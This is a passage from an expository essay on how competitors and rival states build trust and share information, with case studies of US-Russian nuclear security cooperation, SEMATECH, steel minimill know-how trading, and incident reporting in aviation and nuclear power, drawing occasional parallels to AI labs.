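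The final quarrel was over access to the most sensitive buildings. Russian law kept foreigners out of them, so the scientists had designed "assurances", a package of signed certificates, technical reports, photographs and videotape showing that the Russians had installed the equipment and were using it. The Department of Energy accepted assurances in writing in the winter of 1997–98. In 1999 the department demanded greater physical access and refused to sign new contracts at the six most sensitive sites without it. It kept refusing even after the two countries signed another agreement in October 1999 to accept assurances. Some in the Russian security services had suspected that the visits were a cover for spying, and the American demand seemed to confirm this.

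A separate program with the Russian navy avoided most of this. The Russians made it a condition that the same small American team stay throughout. By January 2001, American teams had entered every building in the program that held naval nuclear fuel, but they had no access to 73% of the buildings at the weapons laboratories. Talmadge gives much of the credit to keeping the same staff. In the main program, each departure set negotiations back by months or even years. But the naval program also had a powerful US senator defending it, an unusually independent navy as its partner, and a budget too small for other officials to fight over. Any of these could explain much of its success.

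### What the work achieved

Talmadge's comparison counts sites where work began, so it doesn't measure how much was finished. By February 2000, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the Department of Energy had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them in Russia and other former Soviet states. Most of the 113 buildings held small quantities, and together they accounted for about 50 of 650 metric tons of nuclear material. So although the scientists had gained early access to important sites, not much of the material there had been secured yet.

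The work then sped up. By the end of fiscal year 2006, the US government had spent over $2.2 billion on sites in Russia and elsewhere, and the department reported 175 buildings "secured". GAO warned that some of these had received only limited upgrades. HSToday's summary of a later audit lists modern fences, cameras and accounting equipment at Russian sites, and says that the two countries had completed many but not all of the planned upgrades when cooperation ended in 2014.

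Roth (2015), in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, calls the years after 2005 arguably the most successful period of that cooperation. Putin and George W. Bush agreed in 2005 on a joint plan to speed up the work. Their role complicates the case for leaving such cooperation to scientists.

Hecker makes the largest claim for the program in his epilogue to *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection of participants' accounts. He writes that in nearly 25 years Russia had no nuclear disaster, lost very little material and had no nuclear weapons stolen or sold. But Hecker helped to create the program, and nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without it. Some of the benefit is still hard to doubt, because a night watchman would not have stopped a determined thief.

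### The break

Russian officials had long disliked being treated as recipients of aid. As their country grew richer and more assertive, they saw less reason to let Americans into its nuclear sites. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave a center that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 2013 it let the main agreement on nuclear security expire and replaced it with one that left out the Ministry of Defense.

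After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US government suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and barred Russian scientists from doing research in its laboratories, but it wanted to continue the nuclear security work, which it valued more. That December, Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would end most of the security work too. The nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn told PRI (2015) that, during the crisis in Ukraine, it was no longer politically possible in Russia to describe the country as weak and in need of American help. Hecker thinks each government withheld the cooperation the other wanted as if it were a favor, although both needed all of it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported that Russia also suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research in October 2016.

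Hecker maintained that the scientists' goodwill toward each other had survived. If so, their trust outlasted their institutions' cooperation by years but was not enough to restart it. GAO found in 2020 that cooperation had still not resumed, partly because Russia set conditions that the United States would not meet.

### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The laboratory programs began after relations had started to improve, so they can't show whether contact can cause an improvement. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are a better test because they began in 1957, when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. Scientists attended as individuals, mostly out of public view.

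In the 1960s American participants tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues that defenses against nuclear missiles were dangerous. They argued that a country with such defenses might hope to strike first and shoot down whatever its damaged enemy fired back, and that the enemy would build more missiles to get through. The Soviet scientists did not accept this at first. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such defenses.

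The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the scientists' efforts mattered. He researched *Unarmed Forces* (1999) in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), he describes a report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable. Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the treaty, to justify continued government support for the group. He therefore had a motive to exaggerate the group's influence, though his readers could have checked some of his claims.

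Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms agreement and may have doubted that missile defenses would work. American officials could also have put the same argument to them directly. Kraft (2018) concludes that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly. That seems about right for the ABM Treaty. Soviet scientists plausibly helped their leaders understand an American argument, but it is much less certain that the leaders would otherwise have refused to sign.

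The Soviet and American governments also tried to control contact through Pugwash. The Soviet state supervised its delegation, and in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of its arms control advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists there. Some American members stayed close to the White House, which made them more interesting to the Soviet side. Such ties gave a scientist more to offer, but they also made it harder for him to speak freely and for others to regard him as independent.

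Influence also depended on how the other country was governed. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that networks of disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defense in the 1980s. After 1989 they were freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted, perhaps because persuading a few leaders was no longer enough. The laboratories, which did not need to change national policy, benefited from the same disorder because in 1992 and 1993 the Russian state was too weak to stop Mikhailov from approving their projects himself.

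On balance, the contacts depended on the thaw more than they caused it. Governments ordered the 1988 experiment, refused Hecker's requests until the Soviet Union was collapsing, and shut the programs down in 2014. But contact did help the two countries get more out of a political opening. The weekend approval of 1994 would have been very unlikely between strangers. Pugwash may also have helped bring about an opening, but the evidence for that is weaker.

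### People carry secrets

The FSB's fear of spying was sometimes self-serving, but anyone who learns how a rival works can use that knowledge against that rival. In business, the usual danger is that an employee will leave for a competitor.

Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He left and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought in 2016 for $680 million. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before leaving, including designs for lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings. According to IndustryWeek, Waymo also alleged that he and Uber had planned the theft together in 2015.

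The trial opened on February 5, 2018, and the companies settled on February 9, just before its fifth day (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*). Uber gave Alphabet 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million at one valuation of the company and $184 million at the price SoftBank had just paid. SiliconANGLE (2018) put Alphabet's original demand at $1.86 billion. Uber also promised not to use Waymo's technology. ITPro's *Uber vs Waymo* notes that the settlement included no independent monitor to check this, so Waymo, which had just accused Uber of theft, had to trust it to keep its promise.

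Waymo would have had difficulty proving its case. It had to show that Uber and Levandowski had stolen its technology and put it to use, and Pressman and Lashinsky (2018) thought they probably had not. A court can order a company to return files, but it can't remove what an engineer remembers, and two teams working on the same problem may reach similar designs independently. Suspicion can therefore outlast a lawsuit even when the accused company has done nothing wrong. The AI labs' disputes over hiring raise the same difficulty.

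Secondment, in which an employer lends staff to another organization, carries some of the same risk but gives both sides more control. They agree in advance on what the visitor may see, and the visitor expects to return to their employer. Chipmakers accepted these terms when they sent engineers to SEMATECH, their joint research consortium. If a seconded engineer betrays the host's trust, the host can send the engineer back and complain to an employer that wants the arrangement to continue. Waymo had no such employer to complain to about Levandowski, because his new employer stood to gain from what he knew.

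Engineers still remember what they saw when they return from a secondment, so secondments work best when visitors need to see little that their own employer could exploit. The assurances in the Russian program followed the same principle, since a photograph of an installed camera could satisfy the Americans without showing them the rest of the building. A financial stake is a weaker safeguard. Alphabet had owned shares in Uber since 2013, but that did not prevent the dispute.

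## Why do competing firms share know-how and research?

Although Waymo went to court to keep its engineers' knowledge from a rival, other companies let their engineers share such knowledge with competitors that share theirs in return.

The best-known example comes from American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, describes a study, first published in 1987, of 11 steelmakers in an industry of about 40 producers. He chose the four largest minimill companies and six others at random, then added Quanex because managers elsewhere told him it behaved differently. Managers at every company except Quanex said they routinely traded production know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some companies had trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

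A trade usually began when an engineer with a problem called someone at another company whom he had met at a conference. The second engineer considered whether the answer was vital to his own company and whether the caller was likely to help him later. If the answer was useful but not vital, he helped, and the caller owed him a favor. Nobody kept count of these favors, but managers were clear about whom they dealt with and why. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much they exchanged "depends on what the other guy knows".

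Both engineers could quickly judge whether the trade was fair. The caller found out whether the advice was good by trying it, and the helper could tell how much the caller knew from his questions. Each favor was also small, so an engineer who got nothing back lost little and could stop helping.

Von Hippel's evidence comes from interviews with managers, mostly by telephone. He could check with other companies to confirm who had invented what, but not who had traded with whom. Some managers said they avoided trading with direct rivals, though they knew their know-how might reach those rivals through others. The study is good evidence that competitors trade know-how, but weaker evidence of how often the closest competitors do.

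### What engineers trade and what they keep

Von Hippel explained know-how trading between rivals as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Let V be what a piece is worth to a company when its rival has it too, and let E be the extra value of keeping it from the rival.

| | Value to each company |
|---|---|
| Both share | 2V |
| Neither shares | V + E |
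| Only one shares | V for the one that shares, 2V + E for the other |

Both companies gain from sharing if V is greater than E. Sharing can last if the weight *d* they put on the next round is at least E/V, by the condition for repeated play given earlier. If V is 10 and E is 4, sharing earns each company 20 and secrecy earns it 14, and *d* must be at least 0.4. If E rises to 12, secrecy earns each company 22, which is more than sharing does, so even perfectly patient companies should keep their know-how secret.

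Von Hippel thought that E was low for most know-how, because a company could manage without it or work it out for itself. For example, engineers at a maker of waferboard, a wood product similar to plywood, had a machine that kept jamming. Competitors told them how to prevent this by controlling the moisture in the wood. Without that advice, workers could have gone on clearing the machine by hand until the engineers found the answer.

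One steelmaker that generally shared its know-how had a method with a much higher E. It was the only minimill that could roll a particular shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton, about half the cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod at a minimill in 1981. The company kept the method to itself for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department. The case suggests that engineers and their company may disagree about what is safe to share. Engineers can also have their own reasons to help, such as the prospect of a job with a competitor.

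The value of keeping the same know-how secret can change over time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, and they resumed after the award. Rivals could still have worked out the answers themselves, but not before the deadline. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the model well and suggests that a close race can stop an exchange even between people who have dealt honestly with each other for years.

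Quanex, a specialty steel maker, regarded other specialty producers as its competitors. It told von Hippel that secrecy was normal among them and that it had nothing to learn from minimills, though some minimill managers disagreed. Von Hippel treated information about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin, differently, since all the companies in an industry may benefit from spreading it.

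### Do earlier deals create trust or reveal it?

Companies usually have more at risk in a formal alliance than in a telephone call, and they can choose how much to protect themselves. They may rely on a contract alone or share ownership, for instance by setting up a joint company. Shared ownership gives each partner a stake in the venture and some control over it, but takes more time and money to arrange.

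Economists had mostly explained companies' decisions about sharing ownership in an alliance by the risks of each deal taken separately. Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, also considered the partners' history. Using data on alliances formed between 1970 and 1989 in several industries, he found that companies that had worked together before shared ownership less often than new partners did. He took this as a sign of trust.

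Companies could use lighter safeguards in second alliances even if nobody's trustworthiness or conduct had changed, because they return more often to reliable partners. Suppose half of all new partners are reliable, and companies form a second alliance with 90% of the reliable ones and 20% of the others. Then 82% of second alliances are with reliable partners, so lighter safeguards are sensible. *Social structure and alliance formation patterns* (Gulati, 1995) gives this explanation some support. It proposes that earlier alliances give companies valuable information about how capable and reliable potential partners are.

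Sorting and learning probably both happen, and either can justify more trust in a repeat partner. But sorting is less useful to direct competitors, because a company can drop an unreliable supplier but can't choose its rivals. If sorting explains most of Gulati's result, rivals that have to deal with each other shouldn't expect the same benefit from a long history.

Gulati and Sytch's later study, *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?* (2008), suggests that trust doesn't simply grow with each deal. It examined relationships between two large American carmakers and their suppliers, and found that history contributed to trust but that the relationships went through an early period of ambivalence. Rivals who still feel wary after a few successful deals may therefore be at a normal stage.

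### Fourteen chipmakers and one laboratory

SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers founded in August 1987, required much larger commitments than the minimills' favors. Japanese companies had been taking market share from its members for years. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1989), a Pentagon task force had found Japanese companies ahead in 12 of 25 semiconductor products and processes and American companies ahead in 5. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that 98% of silicon wafers made it through production in Japanese factories, compared with 80% to 90% in American factories.

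The 14 members were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Department of Defense paid about half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. Members also agreed to pay in full for the first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving, so a company couldn't take the first results and immediately stop paying.

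Members lent the consortium engineers as well as money. In September 1989, 181 employees of member companies were working at SEMATECH in Austin, Texas, typically for two years. Members could see how many engineers each company sent, but could not as easily tell whether it was keeping its best ones at home. SEMATECH promised not to hire the engineers permanently without their employer's consent, which removed one reason for holding good people back. Members also had a selfish reason to send good engineers, who would bring the results back with them. One engineer told GAO that his company had screened seven applicants for every one it put forward.

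### From processes to equipment

SEMATECH's planners first intended to run two production lines, one using a memory-chip process from IBM and the other using one from AT&T. Members would improve the processes together and use what they learned in their own factories. This did not work well. Moore recalled that some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. The engineers also found they could do little to improve manufacturing without producing chips in large volumes. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that SEMATECH's charter didn't allow it to make commercial products.

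The members also had habits of secrecy to overcome. Until a 1984 law eased the limits on joint research, chipmakers had mostly talked to each other only at certain conferences, for fear of antitrust law. They also competed on how well they manufactured chips, so in von Hippel's terms E was high for their best processes. At first they kept the consortium's results from outsiders as well. Equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to other chipmakers for a year, and for two years SEMATECH licensed its knowledge only to members.

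The consortium soon turned to the companies that made chipmaking equipment. It devoted about $130 million of its $233 million budget to projects with them in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. All the members needed better machines, and few would lose an advantage if a rival could buy the same ones. Knowledge of how to improve machines is also hard to keep exclusive. Von Hippel had noticed that equipment suppliers in the steel industry were good at spotting changes to machines in customers' plants and quick to tell others about them.

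Some projects with suppliers failed. GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuit patterns on wafers, closed despite a $75 million investment described in *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The change of direction also led some members to leave SEMATECH. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had given up developing advanced manufacturing processes to give money to equipment companies. Irwin and Klenow report no accusation that another member had cheated. The three seem to have left because they wanted the kind of research that was hardest for competitors to do together.

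SEMATECH also loosened its exclusivity rules in late 1991 by suspending the one-year ban on outside sales, which equipment makers and nonmembers had strongly opposed. Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. Some small chipmakers, including Cypress Semiconductor, still stayed out. Their executives said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

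### How the members learned to cooperate

In *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995) studied the consortium through observation, interviews and archives. They describe early disorder and ambiguity, then the growth of a "moral community" in which people and companies contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate and specific return. New practices then gave the cooperation a more settled structure.

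Leadership probably helped. SEMATECH had trouble finding a chief executive until Robert Noyce, an inventor of the integrated circuit, took the job. He and his successor, William Spencer, pressed members to send their best people. Still, some of the visiting engineers promoted pet projects from their own companies that had little to do with SEMATECH's plans, and the consortium set up an investment council to limit the competition for contracts.

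One new practice let competitors exchange sensitive information with little exposure. Members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and SEMATECH circulated the figures without company names, so each company could recognize only its own. CSIS describes a company that learned its electricity cost more than anyone else's and got its supplier to lower the price. By the early 1990s SEMATECH was also holding more than 200 meetings a year on manufacturing technology.

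Browning and colleagues' account is plausible, but it comes from a single consortium that survived. The companies that gave without expecting a specific return had also signed agreements to keep paying, and the government was matching their money. The study therefore can't show that the same goodwill would have developed without those protections.

### Did members rely on the joint research?

Irwin and Klenow studied how the SEMATECH consortium affected its members' research spending. Total spending should have risen if the consortium mainly got members to fund research that would also benefit others, and fallen if it mainly saved them from repeating each other's work. They compared members with nonmembers in a sample of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes and companies' ages. They estimated that membership cut research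 spending by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year across the members in their sample.

If the estimate is right, it is also some evidence of trust. A company that stops its own work on a problem because a joint laboratory is working on it has dropped a precaution, one of the better signs of trust described earlier. But members still did most of their research themselves, and the two-year notice rule gave them some protection if others pulled out. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members about SEMATECH's effect on their spending, only five replied. Two said it had let them spend less, and three said it had made no difference.

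In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reanalyzed Irwin and Klenow's data and had trouble reproducing their results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings on two sets of estimates. Only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of chips, as the SEMATECH members in the sample did, and 12 weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Adding more companies and years did not produce stable estimates. Flamm and Wang concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The estimate that it fell by $300 million is much less certain.

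### The outside threat and the subsidy

Competition from Japan gave the American companies a reason to worry less about helping each other and to exclude Japanese rivals. In 1988 their consortium, SEMATECH, turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC and an American subsidiary of Hitachi. The cooperation continued even after American companies regained market share in the 1990s, with help from a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors. The consortium then opened up to foreign companies, and after it became International SEMATECH in 1999, five of its 13 members were foreign.

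Public money probably mattered more at the start than later. Because the government matched members' contributions, each dollar of dues paid for about two dollars of research, which made joining worthwhile even for a company that doubted its partners' commitment. Clark McFadden, who led the discussion at which Moore spoke, thought that SEMATECH would probably not have formed without the government. In his view, its involvement made most companies feel that they couldn't risk being left out. Federal funding ended in 1996, and the members then contributed more than before. Flamm and Wang consider this the clearest evidence that many of the companies found the consortium valuable.

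The minimill engineers had no subsidy and were not facing a crisis, since their companies were driving the big integrated steelmakers out of many markets. But they traded one small favor at a time and could stop whenever a competitor failed to reciprocate, while SEMATECH's members had to commit millions of dollars for years before they knew whether the research would work.

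## What makes competitors report their accidents to each other?

The minimill engineers could expect a favor back for each piece of advice they gave. A company that tells its competitors about an accident can expect less in return. Its warning may save them from the same mistake, but the company faces blame, lawsuits and lost customers. An AI lab that discloses what one of its models did wrong is in the same position. Incident reporting, which means telling a regulator, a shared body or competitors about accidents and near misses, therefore tends to be rarer than an industry's members would like.

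Suppose an airline's pilots narrowly miss a hill because of an ambiguous landing chart. Warning other airlines would cost the company $2 million on average in bad publicity and legal trouble, and would cut the chance of a crash at another airline by one percentage point. If passengers blame only the airline that crashes, the company may even gain customers when a rival crashes, so it has no selfish reason to warn anyone. But if a crash anywhere would frighten people away from flying and cost the company $300 million, the warning would save it $3 million on average, which is more than the warning costs.

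That second case is an example of shared fate, in which one member's accident damages every member of an industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, found shared fate in both aviation and nuclear power. In the 1950s, when airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly. The reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than 30 years.

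Shared fate is often not enough to make competitors report their accidents. If the warning in the example cost $4 million, the airline would keep quiet. And usually only a few employees know about a near miss, and they could lose their licenses by admitting to it, however much the industry gained.

### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and just missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft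 owners and pilots, the airline was United, and it had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, that the wording of approach clearances confused some of its crews. The FAA reportedly didn't know what to do with the information.

In 1975 the FAA started its own reporting program and offered not to discipline pilots who used it, but hardly any did. AOPA says the program had received no reports after six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which suggests that the FAA had received a few.

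Pilots had good reasons not to report to the FAA, which could fine them or suspend their licenses. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA had run a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, but it withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year. Reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme. Many people in aviation also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data from a supposedly cooperative study of near misses. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, it could not receive the reports itself.

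### Why pilots would report to NASA

NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. It began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976, with money from the FAA. Eisenbraun describes how its staff handled each report:

1. A lawyer or pilot at NASA checked whether the report concerned a crime or an accident. If it did, NASA sent it to the Justice Department or to accident investigators with the reporter's name attached. In all other cases the name stayed at NASA.
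2. An analyst read the report and, in about 16% of cases, tried to telephone the reporter for more details.
3. The analyst detached the strip carrying the reporter's name, returned it as proof of filing, and blotted out anything else that might identify the reporter. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours.
4. The staff entered the rest into a database and destroyed the original after 45 days.

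Before agreeing to recommend the system, aviation organizations also had airline names and aircraft makes removed from the database. Nobody could then use it to count a particular company's mistakes, so airlines had less reason to discourage their pilots from reporting.

The FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in an incident if someone reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA could still act in cases of recklessness or gross negligence, but only on evidence it had obtained elsewhere.

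*NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the program, records 1,464 reports in its first quarter, from which the staff produced 130 bulletins about possible hazards. Combining reports let NASA find problems that each pilot might have blamed on bad luck. For example, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night descended to 3,500 feet as the controller had cleared him to do, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. After this second report of the same problem, NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

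The FAA's own program had already offered to waive discipline, so much of the tenfold rise in reports probably came from changing who received them, along with support from pilots' organizations. But the near-miss scheme lost most of its reports after the FAA revoked immunity, which suggests that pilots cared about both immunity and who received their reports.

The FAA nearly repeated that mistake. In March 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the immunity but keeping the anonymity. The FAA would still not learn who had reported, but it could punish a pilot on other evidence. Bond said that immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman who examined the figures replied that in about 28% of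 the blocked cases the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed.

Many pilots thought that Bond wanted to use their reports against them, although he had proposed nothing of the kind. Eisenbraun attributes much of the outcry to the FAA's poor reputation. The eventual compromise protected only the person who filed a report, and only if the FAA had not already caught that person in another violation. The FAA could still record the new violation but would not impose a fine or suspension.

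The narrower promise was evidently enough, since NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in all. These numbers show that people trust the system, but NASA concedes that no one can know how many crashes it has prevented. The Las Vegas case suggests that Bond's regional directors were too dismissive when they told him in 1979 that the system gave them nothing useful that they didn't already know.

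### Airlines pool their data

ASRS bypasses the companies by collecting reports from individuals. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) instead asks companies to share what they know. It brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, including the FAA.

CAST began in 1997, after American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, with 841 deaths. GAO estimated that if flying grew as expected and the accident rate stayed the same, fatal commercial accidents would rise from about six a year to nine by 2007. Passengers would hear about more crashes even though each flight was as safe as before. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and CAST adopted it.

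Each member of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) sends officials senior enough to commit their organization to action. Membership is voluntary, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. CAST's first team studied ten accidents in which crews had flown aircraft under their control into the ground. It traced the chain of events in each and scored 106 possible remedies by how well each might work. A second team then assessed which were affordable and practical. By October 2007, CAST had adopted 65 safety projects and finished 40.

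An FAA analyst who had worked with CAST for more than ten years wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen by 73%. CAST's analysts estimated this figure rather than counting crashes. They weighted past accidents by severity and judged how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of each one, so the figure's accuracy depends on their judgments about their own projects.

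Fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. NHTSA (2016), the American road safety agency, credits this to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Chance probably contributed too, because CAST's founders acted after an unusually bad run of accidents, and the next few years would probably have been better even without CAST. Still, GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the wider federal program addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997. It is hard to believe that so much work on the main causes of crashes made no difference.

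CAST later moved from studying crashes to looking for warning signs in everyday flights. Airlines contribute pilots' reports and flight data to a shared FAA program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Companies still worry about who else might see this material. In August 2025, the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* proposed to withhold from the public the safety issues that companies submit to a new joint body, with exceptions for crime, falsification and recklessness.

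### Close calls over the Potomac

CAST's second target was to halve the fatality risk again between 2010 and 2025, to one death in 225 million flights, according to FlightGlobal. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people.

People had been reporting the danger for years. Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which she chairs, found:

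- Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024.
- Radar data showed helicopters on two routes coming within 500 feet of airplanes between five and six times a month.
- Another FAA system flagged 874 possible hazards in the area from June 2022 to May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision.
- After a near collision in 2013, a group of local controllers proposed moving or closing the stretch of helicopter route where the aircraft later collided. More senior managers did not act.

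The reporting systems had therefore worked, at least on the airlines' side. The NTSB listed the FAA's failures to review the data and act on recommendations among the probable causes. Some air traffic staff also feared retaliation for raising safety problems. According to the Washington Examiner, an investigator told the board that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. Other controllers said they were comfortable reporting, and they had filed hundreds of reports, so fear can explain only part of the failure.

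The Army took no part in ASIAS. Pilots in the brigade concerned had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision, although they told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns. Feeling free to raise concerns evidently isn't enough to make people report if filing takes effort and they see no result.

Most helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One changed its procedures as soon as it found out, without needing to be persuaded. A scheme that collects reports centrally can miss this simple fix if nobody is responsible for telling the other party.

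### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a precursor. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to send other plants clearer instructions, but these had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979, when much the same thing happened there and part of the core melted.

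American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. It circulates lessons from mishaps and sends teams to find problems that a plant hasn't reported. The teams include staff on loan from other utilities. They usually visit a plant about every two years and spend roughly two weeks there, watching people work and checking records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses the findings with the company's chief executive. It does not publish the ratings.

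*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, describes how INPO uses the ratings. At an annual meeting, INPO's president shows the chief executives how every company scored. An executive with a bad plant has to sit among people whose businesses an accident there could ruin. They have a strong interest in seeing him fix the plant, and they know too much about reactors to accept his excuses.

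A low rating can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so finance directors have a reason to care about criticism they might otherwise leave to the engineers.

In 1979 most of the utilities sold electricity in territories where customers had no other supplier. A utility could admit a problem to another without losing customers to it, so sharing was less risky than it would be for rivals that compete for the same customers, such as two airlines on the same route.

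### Peach Bottom

Problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tested how much pressure fellow executives could apply. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group. In 1985 an inspector from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), saw an operator dozing at the controls.

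INPO kept criticizing the plant, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the two top executives soon left. The plant did not restart until 1989.

In Rees's account, INPO's influence depends on the NRC's backing. The Peach Bottom case supports this. For more than two years the company's managers could put up with their peers' disapproval, because it stayed private and the plant kept earning money. After the shutdown, the board had a reason to listen. INPO's confidentiality probably made companies more open with its inspectors, but it also kept the plant's neighbors from adding to the pressure.

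William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, seems to have drawn a similar lesson. When the commission considered an INPO for oil drilling, he said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

### From Chernobyl to Fukushima

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned people against nuclear power far beyond the Soviet Union. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to exchange reports and review each other's plants. WANO copied much of INPO's method but had no common insurer or single regulator behind it. Any channel for reporting AI incidents between the United States and China would have the same weakness.

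The Tokyo Electric Power Company, a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defenses were designed for a wave of about 6 meters. Managers ordered more study instead of building higher defenses. A wave of roughly 14 meters flooded the plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down.

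WANO's reviewers had mostly examined how well people ran their plants and paid less attention to whether the design could withstand a flood. They also relied heavily on their hosts to be candid, and a company that had deceived its own regulator could deceive visiting engineers too. That October, WANO's members agreed to have every station reviewed at least once every four years and added emergency planning and severe accidents to the reviews.

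TEPCO's decision seriously harmed operators elsewhere. Within months, the German government decided to close all of the country's reactors. Few industries have a stronger shared fate, yet this had not led the other operators to give WANO the means to find such a weakness or make a member correct it.

### Responsible Care

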